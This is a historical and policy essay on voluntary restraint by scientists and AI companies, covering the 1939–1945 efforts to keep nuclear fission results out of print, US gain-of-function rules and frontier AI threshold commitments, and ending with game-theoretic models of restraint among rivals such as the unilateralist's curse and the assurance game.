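# Scientific advisers and voluntary restraint in nuclear weapons, biological weapons and frontier AI

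## What counts as restraint, and how to tell whether it held

Scientists who work on dangerous technologies have sometimes tried to limit them by advising governments against building a weapon, keeping results out of journals, stopping experiments and sending papers for outside review before publication. More recently, AI companies have promised to stop developing a model, or not to release it, under certain conditions. Such limits are easiest to keep before anyone can do what they restrict, so it matters more whether they last after someone has shown that it can be done.

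Most of the cases come from a few fields. Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons. Chemists in Berlin discovered it at the end of 1938, and the United States dropped two fission bombs on Japan in August 1945. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei, and its power is not limited in the way a fission bomb's is. Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. Researchers developed the technique for making it in the early 1970s, which let them move genes from one species into another.

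The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies "gain of function" to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, whether it arises in nature or in a laboratory. The Center for Health Security (2025) points out that this includes a great deal of research that is not high risk. The dispute is chiefly about experiments that make a virus better at spreading or causing disease. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classes gain-of-function research as "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or substantially risk one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or the revival of an extinct agent, and it must also be capable of significant harm to society.

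Frontier models, finally, are AI models at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached so far.

Nuclear science, biology and frontier AI all involve dual-use research, whose results can be used for good but also to make weapons or cause other serious harm. Since 2012, US policy on biology has singled out a more dangerous subset, "dual use research of concern". The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), applies the term to life-sciences work whose results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat".

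### Four places to stop

A scientist, a company or a state can hold back from building a technology, testing it, publishing how it works, releasing it or using it. Holding back from one of these steps does not mean holding back from the others.

The treaties on biological weapons show that states can give up using a weapon long before they give up having it. States that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 promised not to use poison gas or germs in war, but they remained free to develop, produce and stockpile both, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Several states also reserved a right to retaliate in kind, and UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, concludes that these reservations reduced the protocol to a promise not to use these weapons first. States gave up the biological weapons themselves only under a convention that opened for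 signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The later treaty banning nuclear weapons, from 2017, lists the acts it forbids. In UNODA's summary, its parties undertake not to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

AI companies made a similar commitment at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to the UK government, 16 of them agreed that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would define. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company should also have a process for continuing to develop and deploy a model that reaches a threshold only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is the standard form of a threshold commitment, which is a developer's written promise to apply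 stated safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. The text lists developing and deploying separately, so a company can keep its promise about one while breaking its promise about the other.

Publication is often the least restricted stage of research. The US government's 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, but it leaves publication largely to the judgement of authors and editors. Journal editors who receive a manuscript on potentially dangerous work "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including the design of novel biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

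The four points are easiest to tell apart for bombs, where a test is a separate and often visible event. A virologist who alters a virus and finds that it now spreads more easily has built and tested it in one experiment. For AI, the line between testing and deployment is unclear, an ambiguity that Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects and risks of AI, notes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). A developer can also release a model only to selected users, or release only part of it. Even a model that a company withholds from the public has been built, has usually been tested, and may be in daily use by the company's own staff.

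Restraint at one point can also spread to another. Korzekwa's example is nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's installed capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, engineers learned less from building them, and costs rose. If that account is right, limits on use slowed the technology's development. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether the same would happen with AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable with little deployment.

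### Advice is not restraint

An advisory panel is a body of experts that recommends but does not decide, which is close to its legal definition in the United States. The US Code records Congress's view that the function of advisory committees "should be advisory only", with the responsible official or agency deciding the matter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies govern the use of advisory committees?* allows exceptions only by statute or presidential directive. Officials can act against a panel's advice, but panels still matter because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, they are one of only a few formal channels through which private citizens take part in making federal policy.

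Self-imposed restraint is a limit that people who are able to do something place on themselves without legal compulsion. It differs from advice, which has to persuade whoever makes the decision. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, and the president overruled them. In 1974 biologists who could have carried out certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed among themselves not to. Advice fails when the decision-maker rejects it, whereas self-imposed restraint can fail because a member of the group breaks the agreement, a rival outside the group goes ahead, or the members change their minds.

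Real arrangements mix the two. Under the 2026 US policy, an independent review body examines *potentially* dangerous gain-of-function proposals and sends a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. The reviewers are advisers because the agency decides whether to fund the work, but the agency is bound by the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Research institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures. Their restraint may not be entirely self-imposed, however, because the US government adds that failing to adopt the procedures may affect their eligibility for federal funds later.

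Inside a company, the same distinction separates executives who can halt a release from staff, board members and outside evaluators who can only object. To tell which power a body has, one has to find out whether anyone could proceed without its consent, because a title such as "safety board" does not settle the question.

Panels also recommend expansion. The committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 asked in the same report for more production of fissile material and more work on tactical atomic weapons. When the American review body for gain-of-function proposals finds a project acceptable and the agency funds it, the agency has followed the advice without holding anything back. A tally of how often governments take their scientists' advice therefore measures the scientists' influence rather than restraint, since a country could follow all of the advice without ever restraining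 anything.

### The five questions

Every case in the chapters that follow answers to the same questions:

1. What did the scientists or the company advise or promise? The exact wording matters, since a promise not to *use* a weapon is often remembered as a promise not to have it.
2. Who could overrule it? For advice this is usually an official or a head of government. For a company's promise it may be the same executives who made it.
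3. When did somebody demonstrate the capability, and who was it? A demonstrated capability is one that a test, a result or a working system has shown to be real. A demonstration by a rival creates a different pressure from one's own: the rival already has the thing, and holding back no longer keeps it out of the world.
4. How long did the restraint last afterwards? The clock starts at the demonstration. If a laboratory promises in year one never to make something, learns to make it in year ten and drops the promise in year eleven, the restraint lasted one year.
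5. What ended the restraint, or what sustained it?

The answers lead to one of five outcomes.

- *Held*: people still observed the restraint after the capability had been demonstrated and pressure to drop it had appeared. Both conditions are necessary.
- *Held for a time*: the restraint outlasted the demonstration and then ended, because someone broke it, let it lapse or lifted it. Ending is not always failure. A moratorium is an agreed or declared pause, with or without an end date, and one that finishes on its announced date has done what its makers promised.
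- *Rewritten*: those who made the commitment changed its terms and kept a commitment of some kind in force. The change can go either way. The 2026 US policy on high-risk biology replaced one from 2024, according to ASPR's summary of the new policy, and where the older rules put certain work under special oversight, the newer ones forbid federal money for the most dangerous kind.
- *Overruled*: somebody with the authority to do so decided against the advice, or ordered the restraint to end.
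- *Never tested*: nobody demonstrated the capability, or somebody did and no one then pressed for its use.

A case can earn two of these at different dates. A pause may hold for three years until a minister overrules it.

Solar geoengineering, though outside the fields above, shows how the scheme works. It would cool the planet by dispersing aerosols in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion, and reports that climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research on it. Their restraint had two parts. One was a taboo on writing about the subject, which any prominent scientist could break because no authority enforced it. Korzekwa credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking it. Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a much-cited paper on the idea in 2006, and within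 about two years the number of papers had grown by a factor of more than 20. The other part was opposition to outdoor experiments, which has largely survived. But nobody has demonstrated the technique at scale, and Korzekwa is not surprised that it remains undeployed, since the costs of warming are not yet very high and the method would take effect within months or years once somebody wanted it. The outcome for deployment is therefore "never tested", despite the large estimated benefits.

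### Why the record is hard to read

Weapons that nobody built leave few traces. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember new weapons and the visible failures of arms control, while proposals that came to nothing end up in footnotes. He lists many forgotten cases. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the planning stage. Maas suspects there are more such cases, because a government that quietly drops an idea may leave no public record of it.

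Such a list can overcount restraint, though. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment and warns that many need much more analysis. In some, the people in charge thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others, institutions were fighting among themselves. He attributes only "a few" to real concern about risk, treaty obligations, reputation or public pressure. The cases where restraint held may also have been the easy ones. Maas finds that unilateral restraint was easier when development took a long time, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, and when the public was averse to the technology. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing in AI.

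Secrecy can also make restraint look more successful than it was. A government that secretly breaks a promise looks like one that is keeping it until the secret gets out. Korzekwa gives the example of Soviet research on biological weapons. An entry of "held" is therefore always provisional when outsiders cannot inspect. Because quiet restraint and secret violations both go unrecorded, nobody can say with much confidence what share of these promises succeeded, and percentages drawn from the famous cases deserve little trust.

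The effect of restraint also depends on what would have happened without it. If a laboratory pauses an experiment and performs it in 1980, the pause accounts only for the delay between the year in which the laboratory would otherwise have done it and 1980. That earlier year is never observed. Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog discusses electric cars, which had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined, in his account because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries were also poor, and if that was the real obstacle, electric cars would have lost even if buyers had not cared about masculinity. Maas thinks people commonly make the opposite error, assuming that a technology a state rejected because of its risks could never have worked.

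One way to constrain the guess is to ask who was tempted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held off because of the harm to others. This definition is good but hard to satisfy. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But, as Korzekwa says, it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by being early, since demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. In the cases he reviewed, the gain available to any one actor might have been closer to $10 billion or closer to $1 trillion. He calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

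The other way is to use indirect evidence of what would have happened without the pause, such as the behaviour of rivals who did not stop, plans and budgets from before it, or the speed with which work resumed afterwards. Nuclear power offers a rough comparison of this kind. Costs rose in both France and the United States after about 1970, but much more gradually in France, which suggests that something specific to the United States, probably including its regulation, accounts for part of the difference. The comparison doesn't show how large a part, because the two countries differed in more than their rules. For secret weapons programmes, even a comparison this rough is often impossible until the archives open.

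## Keeping nuclear fission results out of print, 1939–1945

The first attempt at restraint in the nuclear field came in the spring of 1939, when a few physicists in the United States tried to keep one kind of result out of the journals while continuing their research. They gave up within weeks. American physicists tried again a year later, and the second arrangement lasted until the government took it over.

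If each fission of a uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron, those neutrons may split other nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the start of 1939, nobody had shown whether uranium released enough neutrons for this to happen.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed his campaign for secrecy from the participants' papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about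 the mechanisms he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he wanted the patent to make money.

### The campaign of 1939

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard took his worry about a chain reaction to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, whose first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered, as Szilard remembered it, that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Both Szilard and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the danger down, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as if the danger were real. Fermi also objected to secrecy on principle, because he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality.

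On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whom he thought likely to run the same experiment. He explained that he was writing only because he might have to send a cable some weeks later. Neutrons from fission could lead to bombs, he wrote, which would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York had discussed holding back publication but had decided nothing. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's two collaborators, recalled that when no cable came, the group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

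The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then met Fermi and pressed him to keep the work secret. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

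When they learned of the French note, Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, since nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would eventually have to join them, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. They let George Pegram, the physicist and dean who oversaw the Columbia group, decide whether to publish, and he took several weeks.

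Meanwhile, Szilard's friends arranged most of a working agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled the plan to Hans Halban, a personal friend and Joliot's other collaborator. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted both that fission would make a devastating explosive and that anyone could keep it secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was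 helping, leaving the French as the only group that had not accepted.

### Why Paris published

Joliot's group cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on 24 February. This was partly a confusion, since the Washington physicists had seen neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission and cannot sustain an explosion. But a later release from the same service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Washington work, so the French had reason to think that the important facts were already coming out in America. Szilard cabled back to explain the difference and asked again whether they would wait. Joliot replied that he thought they should publish now.

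Joliot gave what he said were his only reasons in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand the case for delay and agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. He added that articles explaining the energy in fission had already appeared in scientific journals and newspapers, in France and abroad.

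Joliot's colleagues later remembered other reasons, which Weart collected. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. If the French held back and others published, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed to them much closer than any weapon. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially as its only promoters, so far as they knew, were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the pact more plausible.

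The French also wrongly thought that physicists everywhere were hard at work on neutron release, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The chance that somebody publishes grows with the number of groups able to make a discovery, and Joliot overestimated that number.

The agreement failed in New York partly because of a mistake. Pegram, who did not know how many laboratories had joined, decided that secrecy was hopeless. According to Szilard, one reason was that Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and Rabi concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a promise of secrecy. Szilard gave in, and the Columbia papers appeared in April.

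On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their academy.

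Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned to see what his example might teach about advanced AI, puts this more strongly. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), the study found that Joliot's publication caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. It is hard to be so sure of that. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, finds that the prospect of a bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939, though most physicists thought it a matter for the next generation. Fission was a German discovery, and no German laboratory was going to join a pact aimed at Germany. Had Joliot agreed, the pact might have denied German physicists a number they could have measured for themselves later. That could have delayed them by months, a smaller effect than Weart suggests when he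 says he thinks the plan came within an "inch of success".

The restraint held for a time, by the first section's standard. Physicists at Columbia withheld their papers for about a month after the French had demonstrated neutron release. One refusal was enough to end the restraint because nobody could compel anyone to stay silent.

In July 1939 Szilard told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might later establish "a sort of second line of defense" by stopping certain kinds of publication.

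### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union, both neutral, continued. Szilard appealed to Joliot again in April 1940, citing reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and working on it in secret. He also asked the US government's committee on uranium to act. The committee was formed after Albert Einstein, at Szilard's urging, warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, but it was almost inactive. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, because scientists without a reputation lose more by not publishing. The only response he got came on 27 April, when an admiral attending as an observer proposed that the scientists censor themselves.

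They were already doing so with individual papers. In February Szilard had sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a reactor, a device that sustains a controlled chain reaction, could probably work, and had asked the editor not to print it. He also threatened, through Einstein, to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

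The hardest case was a measurement by Anderson and Fermi of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. When Szilard proposed keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had allowed the 1939 papers to be published, changed his mind and asked Fermi to withhold the value, and Fermi did.

In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. Turner predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn by steps into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that some official effort was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

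But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced element 93, later called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first and most essential step on Turner's route. The journal still had Turner's prediction, unpublished, when it printed this experimental evidence for it. McMillan and Abelson had not seen that their work on new elements had anything to do with fission, so they had no reason to hold it back. A system that relies on authors to identify their own dangerous results will miss those they don't recognise as dangerous. British physicists were among those who protested against the letter's publication.

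Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already working on a remedy. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he had argued for censorship at a committee meeting around the beginning of June, and he became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him any paper related to fission before printing it. His committee would pass the papers around by post for comment, release the harmless ones and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. To protect the authors' priority, Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

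Editors and leading physicists agreed, some with reservations. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, wrote as France was falling that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt that they were "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

Plutonium research at Berkeley tested the new system. The laboratory had published its discovery of element 93 in June 1940, but it held back its work on element 94, plutonium, which its researchers identified that December. Glenn Seaborg's group sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference's (2021) review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

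Breit's plan probably fared better than Szilard's because it did not depend on a foreign laboratory, had the backing of an established institution, and sent papers through editors whether or not their authors suspected a danger. The war was also a large part of why physicists agreed to it. Voluntary secrecy did not have to last long, however. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein describes a gradual shift between 1939 and 1943 from individual self-censorship to journal review, then to civilian government secrecy and finally to military secrecy. The arrangement therefore held after physicists had demonstrated the results it covered, but by the first bomb test, in July 1945, participants were legally bound to comply. The people who set it up had expected it to be temporary.

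### The graphite dispute

The strongest claim for the 1940 secrecy concerns Fermi's carbon measurement. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Two candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. The German programme turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart argues that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if the American value had been published. His argument has some merit, because Werner Heisenberg had predicted a much lower absorption than Bothe measured, and a figure from Fermi's laboratory would have given the Germans a reason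 to suspect impurities in Bothe's graphite. Bothe had little reason to suspect them, since a colleague's analysis of graphite had found no boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that even tiny amounts matter.

Later evidence weakens the claim considerably. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reanalysed the wartime measurements and translated the German reports. They found that physicists in both countries had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which distorted all their results by roughly a fifth. The larger difference was in the raw material. American manufacturers could make graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Germany's main producer had relied on American coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and it turned to coke made from coal as its supplies worsened. Bothe was wrong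 about carbon, but the graphite he tested contained more boron than any that Fermi considered, so he was right that it was impractical.

Park and colleagues also reject a popular explanation from Heisenberg, who in 1967 blamed air trapped between Bothe's blocks. Even one per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption, and their reconstruction rules out an error that large.

The Germans had the clue that Fermi's figure would have given them, because Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, but German scientists sent their findings to the Army Ordnance Office, which distributed them, and the programme still chose heavy water. Park and colleagues regard this as a rational decision given the materials available and the priorities of the war. However, a manager at the graphite producer told Heisenberg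 in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, though a reactor needs tons of it.

Withholding Fermi's number may have removed one reason for the Germans to reconsider graphite, but it is unlikely to have decided the matter. Grace's study for MIRI similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Accounts of the German failure tend to leave out a drawback of the secrecy, which is that publishing Fermi's number could also have redirected British reactor research. The British followed the French scientists who had escaped to England, who also favoured heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

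### What the silence revealed

A reader who knows a field can notice when papers on it stop appearing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and they reported this in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission from the physicists who had been publishing on it two years before. He concluded that they were working in secret on a weapon, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

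His inference was correct, but its effect is uncertain. Soviet agents in Britain had already reported on the British bomb study in 1941, and when the government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, it had both their reports and his letter. The spies could also report how the work was being done, which no one could infer from a gap in the journals. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord takes Soviet espionage as a reason to be sceptical of even the level of secrecy kept at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory.

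Flerov's case shows a weakness in Breit's design in particular. The committee judged each paper by what it would give away, but Flerov learned from the absence of a whole group of authors. To hide that absence, the physicists would have had to keep publishing plausible papers under their own names.

### The Smyth Report

The government itself ended part of the secrecy on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the War Department released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had commissioned it before any bomb existed. The book described the basic physics, the routes to fissile material and the organisation of the work, but left out the details of the weapon's construction.

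Smyth argued for publication in his preface on the grounds that citizens would have to decide what to do about atomic energy and needed information to decide wisely. Groves wanted an official account to show the thousands of people who had helped build the bomb what they could discuss. Hiroshima had revealed the largest secret, that such a bomb would work, and they would now want to talk. In his foreword, Groves wrote that the account contained everything that could safely be released, and he warned of severe penalties under the Espionage Act for disclosing more. Smyth and his reviewers also reasoned that competent scientists elsewhere already knew much of the physics or could soon work it out.

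Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, made a related argument to President Truman that September, in a memorandum Wellerstein quoted to Grace. Bush wrote that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in its construction and in manufacturing, and that the country could not hide the science from Russia without also hiding it from most American scientists.

Former project scientists challenged the limits Groves had set almost immediately, insisting that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. That autumn nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the bomb worked, starting from the Smyth Report and going beyond it wherever their own knowledge allowed (Physics Today, 2012). By early 1946 they had a book manuscript, and the War Department objected.

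## The arithmetic of restraint among rival groups

Szilard's 1939 plan required every laboratory that could measure neutron release to withhold its results, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end it. Simple models from probability and game theory show how, when several groups can each act and none can stop the others, the chance that everyone holds back depends on the number of groups, what they want and what they know about each other.

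### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that n groups have made the same dangerous discovery and that each decides independently whether to release it. If each releases it with probability q, all of them hold back with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.1, the chance of a release is 10 per cent with one group, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten, although each group is still 90 per cent likely to hold back.

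*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group may release something harmful even when every group cares only about the common good. In the paper's model, a release has a true value, which may be negative, and each group's estimate of it contains an independent random error. A group releases if its estimate is positive. The most optimistic group therefore decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when the average is accurate. If the true value lies one standard deviation of the error below zero, each group has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about half.

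The opposite error is rare in this model. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that a beneficial release fails to happen only if every group underestimates its value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, and they write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project. That overstates his role, since George Thomson had decided in the spring of 1939 to warn the British government. But Rotblat's case does show that other physicists' silence could achieve little once one of them had reconsidered.

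The formula assumes that the groups judge independently. Real rivals read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they will often make the same mistakes. If their judgements agreed perfectly, ten groups would behave like one and the chance of a release would be 10 per cent. With five groups that shared one judgement half of the time and judged independently the rest, the chance would be about 25 per cent.

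Correlation thus lowers the risk for a given q, but it also makes consulting the other groups less useful. Five independent groups that put the release to a majority vote would wrongly approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. Five groups with identical errors would wrongly approve it 10 per cent of the time, the same rate as one group deciding alone. Groups can also influence each other's willingness to release. The French physicists published partly because they thought that others were about to. If each group becomes more willing to release when it sees more competitors, q rises with n, and a calculation with a fixed q understates the risk.

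### Remedies and vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group able to act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways of applying it:

- Groups can share their evidence and reasoning. With a dangerous discovery, however, sharing the evidence may amount to releasing it.
- A group that cannot consult anyone can correct its own estimate, by asking what the release would be worth if every other group had decided against it. In one worked case, where the true value and the errors vary equally, two groups should release only if their estimates exceed 0.54 standard deviations, and four only above 1.
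- Groups can keep their own opinions and leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. They can also guess how such a vote would go.

Breit's committee of 1940 is an example of the last of these. National laws help less when many countries have the discovery, because the outcome then depends on the most permissive country.

The same arithmetic applies when any one group can block something useful. If five groups must all consent to a beneficial release and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give as examples treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Requiring unanimous consent before a release would therefore prevent many harmful releases but also many good ones. A single group can also block an agreement to hold back if the agreement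 takes effect only when everybody joins.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle, that history may favour people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam war, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them in the right direction. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its criticism on this concession about history. The objection is a good one against a general habit of conformity, but it has less force for weapon designs or dangerous viruses, because nobody can take back a mistaken release.

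Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues' own correction supports this, because groups that allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic can avoid most of the loss without communicating. They do need to know roughly how many other groups there are.

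### Two games

The curse applies to groups with a common aim. Rivals also want to beat each other, so a better estimate of the harm may not stop them. Whether they can hold back together depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back.

In the tables below, two rivals, A and B, each choose to hold or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

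| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The other is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. The payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which discusses a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

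| Assurance game | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1.0, though they would get 2.5 each if both held. Even if an inspector proved to A that B was holding, A would still race, because racing would bring 3.2 and holding only 2.5.

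In the assurance game, by contrast, proof that B is holding back leads A to hold back too, because A gets 10 if both hold back and only 2 if it races ahead alone. A's only reason to race is the fear that B will, and verification removes that fear.

Verification does not need to be very good. If A thinks that B will hold with probability p, holding is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman argue that mutual restraint is so much better than a race to superintelligence that imperfect verification would be enough. The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that B would hold.

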